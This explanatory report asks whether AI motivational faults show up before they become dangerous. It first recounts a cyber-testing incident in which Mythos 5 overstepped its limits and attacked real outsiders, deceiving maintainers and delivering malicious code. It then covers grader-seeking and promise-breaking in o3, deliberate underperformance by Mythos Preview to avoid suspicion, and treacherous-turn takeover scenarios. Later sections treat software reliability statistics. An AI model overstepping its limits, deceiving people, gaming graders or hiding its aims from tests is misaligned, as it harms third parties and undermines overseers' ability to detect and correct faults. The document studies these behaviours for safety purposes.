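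The frequency of such conduct depends heavily on how the model is used. Mythos 5 went beyond its limits in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Separately, Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts and found only the four incidents it already knew of, which involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. But few of those transcripts came from a model that had both instructions to attack something and an open internet connection.

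### Replaying the run

Both organisations replayed the worst run from various points, with simulated responses in place of the real internet. Bot Mutiny reports that in Anthropic's replays from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. The rate fell to 13% when the researchers edited its earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that the attack had a kind of "momentum".

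Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI tested the effect of evidence in more detail in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They started from the summary the model would have had just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 statements implying or stating outright that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. In parallel, they asked it directly whether an attack would be harmful and against the rules.

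With about four of the added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that it would. With all 16, it still carried on with the attack in every one of the 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25. The explicit ban usually worked, but facts from which the model could have inferred that the attack was wrong had no measurable effect on its behavior.

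Anthropic's early edits worked far better than AISI's, probably because of timing. AISI's replays began after the model had chosen its target and written the code. The edits also differed in content. Anthropic put a concern about harm into the model's own reasoning, while AISI mostly added facts to the model's notes. If timing is the main reason, people who supervise long tasks will find it much easier to prevent this kind of failure than to talk a model out of it.

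Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security challenges in which a model could attack an uninvolved third party. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to the third party in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Four other models did so in 1% of runs or fewer. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs, its output correctly stated that its tools were returning made-up results. Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to recognise that they were being tested.

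### Why the attack went so far

The faulty instructions were part of the cause. AISI thinks a nearly impossible task pushes a model towards more creative methods and more rule-breaking. But in some runs the model overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

AISI's own decisions also contributed. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. The effect was similar to widening the agents' permissions, because a more capable model could do more with the same access.

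An early error also seems to have grown. According to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026), the attack lasted through nine cycles of compaction. The resulting summaries called the maintainer a "persona" and described parts of the real environment as simulated. As the model continued the task in AISI's replays, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, without any new evidence. The summaries can't be the whole explanation, however, because the model still attacked after AISI's researchers replaced the misleading words with neutral ones.

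Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to go on. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model in the comparison. The researchers found no clearly bad argument that the maintainer was real, whereas random mistakes would have produced bad arguments for both conclusions.

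The researchers suggest that training may have favoured models that reason towards conclusions that help them complete the task, whether or not the evidence supports those conclusions. This would be a case of strong optimisation on a flawed reward. However, the researchers had no access to the training data and call their evidence indirect. Anthropic did have access, and looked for the origin of similar reasoning after its own four incidents. It found examples in training runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. Adding environments designed to teach good conduct did reduce the bias. A fault in training therefore remains likely, but nobody has shown which fault it was.

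### Whether there were milder signs

The conjecture predicts that people would have seen milder versions of this fault before July 2026. They had, if the fault is a willingness to break rules or cause damage to finish a task. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat in training, but noticed this only late in the process. Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, searched a computer's running processes for users' credentials. The safety assessment of Mythos 5, published before the incident, stated that the model sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions" to serve a user's goals. Anthropic had also found signs inside the model that it represented these actions as transgressive while taking them.

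If the fault is described as a readiness to deceive strangers, there was no known warning. AISI had never before seen a model use social engineering against real people, and Anthropic had not seen it in any earlier incident or internal test. The broader description is probably better, because the model lied to the maintainers only to complete its task. But a developer who knew of the broader tendency would still have had to imagine this form of it to test for it.

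The milder signs were also a poor guide to how severe the fault was. Before the incident, Anthropic had tested Mythos 5 and judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 then tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8, though Opus 4.8 ran out of space in about three-quarters of its runs and its rate might otherwise have been higher. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

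AISI's later tests suggest that the models' reasoning might have given a better warning. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as difficulty opening an account, rather than harm to outsiders. Järviniemi and colleagues note that this may partly explain why attacks became more common in the more capable models that followed. When a weak model gives up for practical reasons, its actions look harmless, and only someone who reads its reasoning will learn that a stronger model might go ahead.

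The oldest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, six months before AISI's. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other people's systems after it had been unable to abandon its task. Transcripts recorded the break-in, but Anthropic's first search missed them, so it didn't discover the incident until August, after AISI's had already happened.

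## Faults that a capable system could hide

The main objection to the visibility claim is that a capable system with a motivational fault may also have a reason to hide it. Scott Alexander, in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), grants much of the conjecture. He writes that all technologies start off buggy. New rockets usually explode on the launchpad, early versions of programs crash, and chatbots make up citations. He expects people to notice and fix most bugs in future AI too, but he makes an exception for bugs in a system's motivations.

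In Alexander's example, developers train an AI to make cake, but it ends up wanting a particular arrangement of sugar and fat molecules. Cake satisfies this desire 94%, and a bizarre crystal that no human would care about satisfies it 99.9%. The AI knows that people would switch it off or retrain it if it started making crystals, so it has good reason to keep making cake until nobody can stop it. He compares the AI to an American who secretly supports the Soviet Union. A foolish one would say so in the town square, but a clever one would act like a patriot, spend years getting into the CIA and wait for a chance to pass on secrets.

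Few people would make good sleeper agents. Most would-be traitors also want ordinary things like food and a family, and most lie badly. An AI might not have these weaknesses. If so, developers who fix bugs as they appear would find the ones that make a system too stupid to hide its failures and miss the ones that make it a good sleeper agent. Alexander thinks an alarming failure would then happen only by luck, for example if a purely cognitive bug led an AI to kill many people but not everyone. He still thought humanity would probably survive, and put the risk that it wouldn't at about a third.

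### The treacherous turn

Alexander's sleeper agent is a version of the treacherous turn, which Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his scenario, a weak AI cooperates, and does so better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and starts reshaping the world according to its own values. An excerpt from the book, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, includes a story about how people might come to trust such a system.

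In the story, AI gradually takes over the operation of trains, cars and military vehicles. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame the AIs' errors of judgement, so engineers build smarter ones, which have fewer accidents. People conclude, with real data to support them, that smarter AI is safer. Then a research group tests a much more general AI in a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and grows more confident in its behaviour as it becomes more intelligent. Anyone who still objects has to argue against a long history of false alarms and a clear trend. The researchers let the AI out, and it destroys humanity.

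For most of this story, the conjecture looks true because faults appear early, people see them, and repairs make the systems more reliable. But every accident comes from poor judgement, so the falling accident rate measures only skill, not what a system would do once it was skilled enough to defy its makers. Bostrom concludes that greater intelligence makes a dumb system safer but a smart one more dangerous.

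Even a visible malfunction could mislead people. Bostrom points out that an AI might not care about its own survival if it expected its builders to give its successor similar goals. It could then choose to malfunction so that engineers would study the failure, think they had learned from it, and trust the next system more. This is far-fetched for present models, but developers facing a very strategic system could not assume its early faults were genuine.

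A treacherous turn doesn't have to begin with deceit, as with Yudkowsky's smile-maximising machine. An AI whose goal was to make its project's sponsor happy would be helpful until it realised that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it was still too weak to resist people then, it would have a reason to hide what it had realised.

Bostrom's story is an argument about incentives, and the evidence so far only partly fits it. The most capable models that Rabanser and colleagues tested broke an airline's rules least often, as the story would suggest. But in AISI's simulated challenges, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders far more often than the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anyone who follows such results has little reason to believe that smarter AI is always safer, so people may be less complacent than those in the story.

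### The sordid stumble

According to *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in a 2016 reply to Bostrom that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". A system with bad values would therefore reveal them by mistake while it was still weak, and its developers would see the problem. Some writers call this scenario the "sordid stumble".

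Faking takes extra work. Like an honest system, a faker must work out what people want, but it must also keep track of its own aim and judge when somebody is watching. If this gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving itself away on each task, it is almost certain to do so at least once over 10,000 tasks (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 99.995%).

Somebody also has to understand the slip. If people mistake 99 out of 100 such slips for ordinary bugs, the chance that they recognise even one over those 10,000 tasks is only about 10%. Alexander similarly worries that people might decide that one cake-making robot went insane in one weird situation and that all the others are fine, much as a car company might deny a defect and refuse a recall. Unlike the cars, the robots would be helping to hide the defect. He took some comfort from how alarmed people had been by the Bing chatbot's fairly mild misbehaviour.

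The comparison with a web of lies probably exaggerates how hard faking is. A human impostor has to remember many falsehoods, but Alexander's cake-maker mostly makes cake, and has to lie only when somebody asks about its aims or examines its reasoning.

Goertzel's argument also requires human values to be fairly easy to acquire. The LessWrong entry notes that many tasks reward general capability, while relatively few reward having exactly human goals. This makes a stumble less likely, because a system could become skilled enough to hide a bad aim before anything had corrected it. Large language models also learn a great deal from text about what people approve of, so knowing which behaviour to imitate is unlikely to be the hard part.

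### Coherence, awareness and speed

A system is more likely to wait for the right moment to act if it is coherent, meaning that it consistently pursues one aim. Alexander sees some reason to expect coherence to rise with intelligence, since ants run on reflexes while humans sometimes act strategically. But GPT models turned out much smarter than he had expected anything with so little coherence to be. He would expect humanity to die if AI became single-minded at an IQ of around 150, but to muddle through if this happened only at 1,000. Hägele and colleagues found that failures get more erratic as models reason for longer, which slightly favours the view that AI will stumble rather than wait, although a model can pursue a steady aim by erratic means.

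A less single-minded system might not hide its fault. The cake-maker likes cake nearly as much as sugar crystals, so it might be content to make cake forever. Alexander also imagines it offering to show people exactly what went wrong with its motivational system in exchange for a million dollars to spend on crystals, or siding with humans against a steak-making robot that secretly wants protein crystals.

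To hide a fault on purpose, a system must also know that it has developers who are watching it and would change it. When Bostrom wrote his book, the idea that a system would know this was speculation about future machines. It is now a fairly safe assumption, because current models sometimes reason explicitly about their graders and tests.

The faster AI progresses, the shorter the stage in which a system has a bad aim but can't yet hide it well. titotal's two thresholds, for attempting a takeover and for succeeding, come after this stage. In the worst case Alexander describes, 999 training runs out of 1,000 produce a collection of habits and one produces a coherent agent, and AI goes from an IQ of 90 to 1,000 with almost nothing in between. He thought the gradual progress of the preceding years made this less likely, but progress has since sped up.

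### When trial and error fails

Faults can stay hidden without any deceit. In most technical fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and repeat until it works. John Wentworth's essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that humanity will probably survive if this process works for AI, so people who want to reduce the risk should focus on cases where it doesn't. Two well-known cases are a sudden jump in ability and a deceptive AI, but Wentworth thinks some simpler ones are at least as robust.

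Faults can stay hidden because people reward hiding them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the software stop reporting errors, so it fails silently and the customers are no better off. He thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that Ziegler and colleagues used on GPT-2, has the same effect. It fixes some problems, but it also favours faults that the human raters systematically overlook. The model doesn't have to deceive anyone deliberately, so this can happen even at low levels of capability.

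GPT-2's copied summaries were a small example, but the researchers found the problem by measuring copying separately. This suggests that developers can still find such faults if they keep some source of information that training hasn't shaped. Wentworth considers RLHF "uniquely terrible" because it makes problems less visible, but this seems too strong if developers have other ways to find them. He also addresses the objection that organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time and humanity is still here. He answers that people often learn of those problems only after a disaster, and that 20th-century technology made it hard for any disaster to kill everyone.

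People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. It works, and the design spreads around the world. Nobody thinks to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, though the model would have answered that it could. Leaded petrol is a real example. It made engines run more smoothly, and only a large test lasting decades would have revealed the harm.

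An AI adviser could suggest better questions, but people would need a way to check its advice. Wentworth describes a medieval lord who watches a stranger make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. If one adviser warns that the powder will explode and another promises that the ceremony lets people see distant places, the lord doesn't know enough to tell who is right.

Wentworth takes a third problem from Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work, but someone who wants to help Bob decide whether to vote for Alice has no comparable measure of success. Machine learning makes people much better at reaching easily measured goals, such as reducing reported crimes, but helps less with the goals behind them, such as reducing crime. Christiano expects people to correct the measures for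 a while, until the systems become too complex for people to reason about. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The second half of Christiano's essay is closer to Bostrom. Training searches through a huge number of policies, or ways of deciding what to do, and keeps those that score well. A policy that sought influence for its own sake would score well too, because good performance is a way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how common such policies would be. They might be common because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training modifies successful policies gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before its influence-seeking became sophisticated enough to help it score well.

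Christiano, unlike Bostrom, expects some visible disasters. For example, an automated company might disappear with its money. But if people are good at stopping small failures, he thinks they may never see a medium-sized one that serves as a warning, and may lack the will to act until many systems fail at once during some other crisis. In that case, each successful repair would make a deeper problem harder to see by removing some of the evidence for it.

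### When trial and error could succeed

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Max Harms asks whether trial and error is certain to fail. He had proposed building AI whose only goal is to be corrigible, which roughly means letting people correct it and shut it down. Wentworth had cited Harms's essay as a reason why ordinary training could never produce such a system. Harms agrees that it probably wouldn't, and that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless, but he doesn't think anyone can know that the attempt would fail.

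Harms imagines an AI called Yunna that is comparable to a thousand fast, cooperative people with an IQ of 150. It thinks in language that people can read, specialists study its internal workings, and its security matches that of today's most paranoid organisations. Its training rewards it for shutting down on request and for reporting schemes by its own copies. The training examples contain mistakes, so it is only roughly corrigible, but Harms still expects it to work to find its own flaws. Careful observers might notice a jump in its abilities, and a panel of sceptical researchers could check its philosophical arguments.

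Harms roughly guesses that the chance of disaster is 25% from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception and hidden problems, and 70% from confusion about what people want. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. Raising the figure for deception and hidden problems to 90% would lower that chance to about 2%. With the original figures, it could be as high as 30% if the three dangers tended to occur together.

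In the comments, Wentworth objected that training rewards only a system's output, so it can't favour a real search of Yunna's own mind for schemes over text that convincingly imitates one. Harms compared this to teaching algebra. A teacher can't see a student's understanding, but a student who solves harder problems and explains the principles, even with the teacher out of the room, very probably understands. Motives are harder to test than skills, but behaviour still provides some evidence. For example, if we suspect that a beaver builds dams to stop the sound of running water, we can play that sound through a loudspeaker and see whether the beaver tries to build over the loudspeaker.

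Harms admits that a capable AI, unlike a beaver, might know about the experiment. Wentworth goes further. He thinks people who use easily observed things as evidence of hidden ones usually misunderstand the connection and would do better to ignore the evidence. This seems too strong as a general rule, since doctors often diagnose hidden diseases from symptoms. But doctors can check their diagnoses against later outcomes, and no such check yet exists for an advanced AI's goals.

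### Models that side with their grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research ran something like the beaver experiment on language models. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader here is any automated process that scores the model's work. A reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed what models believed about what the grader rewards and what the developers want.

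They generated thousands of artificial memos, articles and manuals from a world in which, for example, the grader prefers one style of Python code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never showed a model acting on the preferences. For a style *f*, the basic measure is

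gap = R(grader wants *f*, leadership doesn't) − R(leadership wants *f*, grader doesn't)

where R is the share of answers in that style. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents had to cover both parties because in trials with only one, models tended to infer that the others wanted the same thing.

Researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, how much the model favored one side over the other hardly changed between versions.

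Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to complete the task. The table shows the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

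A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. When the models believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version broke fewer promises than the early one. Developers who tested only under that condition would have concluded that training had made the model more honest. That conclusion resembles, on a very small scale, the false lesson in Bostrom's story.

The experiment doesn't show that the late version was hiding a long-term aim. Its written reasoning often stated the choice openly, and in one transcript described the plan as "explicit deception". A model that seeks approval for its own sake also has no reason to wait years for an opportunity. It will misbehave whenever it predicts that a grader will reward it for doing so, so developers may well notice. A model that seeks approval to protect some other aim would be much closer to a sleeper agent, but the experiment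 can't distinguish the two.

The method did pick out models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training is narrower, since it comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this type of reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a result would be hard to interpret, because their method had needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably. Still, reinforcement learning may not always affect models as it affected o3.

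### Why such traits could spread

Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), introduced a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. A simplified calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose a model shows a trait in a share *p* of its attempts, and a single weight *z* sets the log-odds of the trait, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. Under the simple training rule from the start of this report, one step changes *z* on average by

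Δ*z* = η · *p*(1 − *p*) · (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

where *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the average rewards with and without the trait, and η is the step size. The trait spreads if it raises the average reward across all the training tasks.

Suppose a narrow trick adds 0.2 to the reward on one kind of task and nothing on others, while a habit of working out what the grader wants adds 0.05 on every kind. If developers train only on the first kind, the trick has four times the advantage of the habit. If they train equally on ten kinds, the trick's average advantage falls to 0.02, so the habit spreads faster. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework likewise predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that, with enough variety, reward-seeking can dominate even if it starts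 very rare.

The formula also shows why rewards can't remove a well-hidden fault. If a system with a bad aim behaves throughout training exactly as a good one would, *r*₁ equals *r*₀, and the rewards neither strengthen nor weaken the aim. A hidden aim could therefore persist, but the formula doesn't show how likely one is to arise.

Good traits can also spread beyond the cases covered in training. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compares two models trained with the same amount of computation. For one of them, the researchers replaced 5% of the usual training data with examples meant to reinforce beneficial traits. That model scored 0.607 on a test of those traits, compared with 0.406 for the other. It also did better on independently built alignment tests, including one on deceptive tool use, which the added examples did not cover. These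 results are encouraging, but a model that had merely learned what alignment graders reward would also do better on such tests.

### When a model knows it is in a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes any such improvement harder to interpret. Suppose a model attacks outsiders in 20% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it goes from recognising 10% of tests to recognising 80%, the measured attack rate falls from 18% to 4%, although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed. AISI's finding that newer Claude models attacked less but recognised tests more often is ambiguous for this reason.

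Reading a model's reasoning reveals some of this awareness. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, 30% to 32% of transcripts from the early and late versions of o3 contained discussion of the grader, but 39% to 42% contained actions aimed at it. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have missed some of these cases.

Researchers can find more by looking inside the model. Højmark and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished environments where cheating was easier from those where it was harder, increasingly so as training went on. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned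 less reward, so the representation was affecting its behaviour. These results partly weaken the objection to visibility, because researchers could still detect awareness that was absent from the written reasoning.

In the clearest case of hiding, Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But it wrote this reason down, and Anthropic found it. The concealment fits Bostrom's account, although writing down the reason was a mistake that fits Goertzel's.

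Models sometimes recognise tests for reward-seeking as well. In transcripts that Højmark and colleagues selected as examples, one model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that, and another treated a stated grader preference as a trap. A third, GPT-5.5, took the conflict between grader and user preferences for a test and wrote the code in the users' preferred style, and all three would have passed. Partly because models can recognise such tests, the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the preferences in the prompt. They are unsure whether the method will work on future models that can recognise a planted belief.

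Evaluation awareness alone is no evidence that a model has bad aims, since an honest model might also detect that it is being tested. But it does make good test results weaker evidence that a model's aims are good. Apollo Research reported in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that testing current models for scheming had become its second priority, behind studying how trends in training shape behaviour. It still found the tests useful for generating hypotheses, but wrote that they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

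## What debugging does to the number of faults

Ordinary software generally can't conceal its faults on purpose, and engineers have long experience of removing them. They run the program, record each failure, fix its cause and run it again. If the fixes work, failures become rarer. Littlewood and Strigini report in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that one type of AT&T telephone switch was out of service for less than two hours in 40 years, though its designers also relied heavily on redundancy and automatic recovery. The conjecture amounts to a prediction that learned systems will improve in the same way.

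### A curve that levels off

A reliability growth model is a formula that uses a program's past failures to estimate how reliable it is now and how much further debugging will help. Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, proposed one of the best known. In its usual form, the program starts with about *a* faults, all equally easy to find, and testers fix each one as soon as it causes a failure. They find faults at a rate of *b* times the number left, so the expected number found by time *t* is

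m(*t*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*))

With *a* = 100 and *b* = 0.02 per hour, testers find about 86 faults in the first 100 hours and leave about 14. The program fails twice an hour at the start and about once every 3.7 hours at the end. Another 100 hours of testing would leave about two faults.

Engineers don't know *a* and *b* in advance, so they choose the values that best fit the failures so far. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that no growth model is accurate for every program and that nobody can tell beforehand which will suit a new program. So engineers apply several models to the same failure record and see which predicts best. This often works well for modest reliability goals.

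Real debugging tends to slow down more than the simple curve implies. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total running time under test rose nearly twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units. On the Goel-Okumoto curve, the time between failures grows exponentially, so it should eventually have grown faster than the total running time.

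Their explanation is that some faults cause failures much more often than others. Testers run into the frequent ones first and remove them. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) builds on a pattern seen at Siemens and elsewhere, in which each fault's failure rate is a fixed fraction of the one before. If the worst fault causes a failure every hour and each further fault causes failures 90% as often as the one before, the 100th causes a failure about once every four years.

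### Which fixes matter

The classic evidence comes from Ed Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Around 2% of the faults caused most of the failures, according to *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001). Xingyu Zhao (2026) calculates in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that removing 100 of the 5,000-year faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many.

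Adams concluded that most of the benefit of fixing faults early came from fixing a small number of frequent ones, which showed up soon after release. Once a product had been in use for hundreds of months, the typical customer did better by fixing faults only when they caused trouble than by installing every fix in advance, partly because fixes introduced new errors.

Ordinary software therefore becomes reliable while it still contains many faults. If learned systems improve the same way, the conjecture can be true only of faults that cause failures often enough to matter, and a reliable system may still contain the others.

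Adams's advice suited a customer with one installation and failures of roughly similar severity. A fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years of use will cause 200 a year across a million copies in constant use. If one of those failures could be catastrophic, developers can't sensibly leave the fault alone just because each user is unlikely to encounter it.

The number of faults testers have found is also a poor guide to how many are left. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* describes a study by Fenton and Ohlsson of two releases of a large commercial system with many hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults testers found before release were in modules that later had almost none in operation. Finding many faults in a module was more likely a sign of thorough testing than of bad programming. By the same logic, an AI company that publishes many faults in its model may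 have looked harder than its competitors.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Two teams that test the same program independently can estimate how many faults both have missed. The method comes from ecology, where biologists mark the animals in one catch and count how many in the next catch are marked. Software engineers have used it since Eick and colleagues applied it to software inspections, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts.

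Suppose one team finds 40 faults and the other finds 30, with 24 in common. The second team has found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 30 finds are 60% of all the faults, so the total is

40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together the teams have found 46 different faults, which suggests that four remain unseen.

The estimate depends on the teams working independently. If the second team had read the first team's list and only confirmed 30 of its 40 faults, the formula would give a total of 40, implying that none remained. If the teams had divided the program between them, they would have found few of the same faults, and the estimate would be too high. The method also assumes that all faults are about equally easy to find. When they aren't, the estimate tends to be too low.

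### Easy faults and hard ones

Suppose a system has 90 easy faults, each of which a round of testing finds with probability 0.9, and 10 hard ones, each of which it finds with probability 0.1. Testers fix everything they find. On average, three rounds go like this:

| Round | Easy faults found | Hard faults found | All found | Easy faults left | Hard faults left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 82 | 9 | 9 |
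| 2 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 7.3 |

About seven faults remain after the third round, nearly all of them hard ones. Testers see only the number found in each round, about 82, 9 and 2, so the job looks nearly finished. A growth curve fitted to the first two rounds levels off at about 92 faults, and the third round brings the total found to about 93, so the model appears to be right.

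Two independent teams would be misled in the same way. In one round, each would find about 82 faults, with 73 in common. The overlap formula gives an estimated total of 92. The teams would have found 91 between them, so they would expect one more fault, when nine remain.

It would take about seven more rounds of the same kind of testing to halve the number of hard faults. A single round of a new kind of test that had a 50% chance of finding each one would do about as well. So when tests find few new faults, developers have better reason to change the tests than to declare the system reliable.

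The calculation doesn't show whether the hard-to-find faults are severe. They may be harmless. But a fault that appears only when an agent has unusual permissions, for example, could be both hard to find in ordinary tests and severe. Debugging would then remove the milder faults first, as the conjecture predicts, without giving any warning of the worst one.

A fitted curve can also suggest that faults are running out when the data don't support that. In *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, Huynh (2026) fitted a growth curve to 14 days of an IBM failure record known as Entry. Over those days, the curve showed failures accumulating at an increasing rate. When extended to 21 days, the curve began to slow at about day 14.6, just after the end of the data it was fitted to. The slowdown came from the choice of formula, not from an observed drop in failures.

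### A limit that holds for any mix of faults

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, showed that engineers can still set an upper limit on the failure rate without knowing how easy each fault is to find. A fault that causes failures at a rate λ has a probability e^(−λ*t*) of surviving undetected for a time *t*. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after that time is therefore λe^(−λ*t*). This is small if λ is large, because testers will probably have removed the fault, and small if λ is tiny, because the fault hardly ever acts. The worst case is λ = 1/*t*, which gives 1/(e*t*). For a program that started with *N* faults,

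failure rate after time *t* ≤ *N* / (e*t*)

With 100 faults and 1,000 hours of use, the limit on the failure rate is one failure every 27 hours. The Goel-Okumoto curve with *b* = 0.02 predicts one failure in about 28,000 years. The difference is entirely due to the curve's assumption that all faults are equally easy to find.

Bishop and Bloomfield compared their limit with several real failure records. One type of telephone exchange sometimes did more than ten times better than the limit. But its reliability sometimes fell after years of use, apparently because the makers had installed exchanges at new sites, where different configurations and call patterns activated new faults.

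### What changes with learned systems

These methods assume that faults are countable, repairs introduce no new faults, the operating profile is stable and, for the overlap estimate, testers find faults independently. Ordinary software violates all four assumptions to some extent. Xingyu Zhao argues that the basic ideas of software reliability still apply to language models but that the modelling becomes much harder.

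Two engineers can agree that they have found the same fault in a conventional program because it usually has a place in the code, but faults in a language model can't be matched this way. If one tester reports that a coding agent deletes failing tests and another reports that it rewrites them to pass, these could be two faults or a single tendency to fake success. If a stricter rule for matching reports reduced the number of faults counted as found by both teams from 24 to 12, the estimated total would double from 50 to 100.

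The way a user writes a request adds to the difficulty. Zhao cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older language model, by up to 76 percentage points. Such a weakness could count as one fault or as thousands. Bishop and Bloomfield note that if a program had infinitely many infinitely small faults, fixing them one at a time would leave its failure rate unchanged. Learned systems are probably not that hard to improve, because one round of training can change behaviour on many inputs. But developers who patch individual bad answers may be closer to that case than they think.

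Hatton mentions experiments on ordinary software in which one correction in seven was itself faulty. If one repair in seven adds a new fault, a program with 100 faults will need about 117 repairs, because the new faults need fixing too. If repairs added an average of one new fault each, debugging would never end. The average number of new faults per repair is hard even to define for a learned system, because retraining changes weights that much of its other behaviour depends on.

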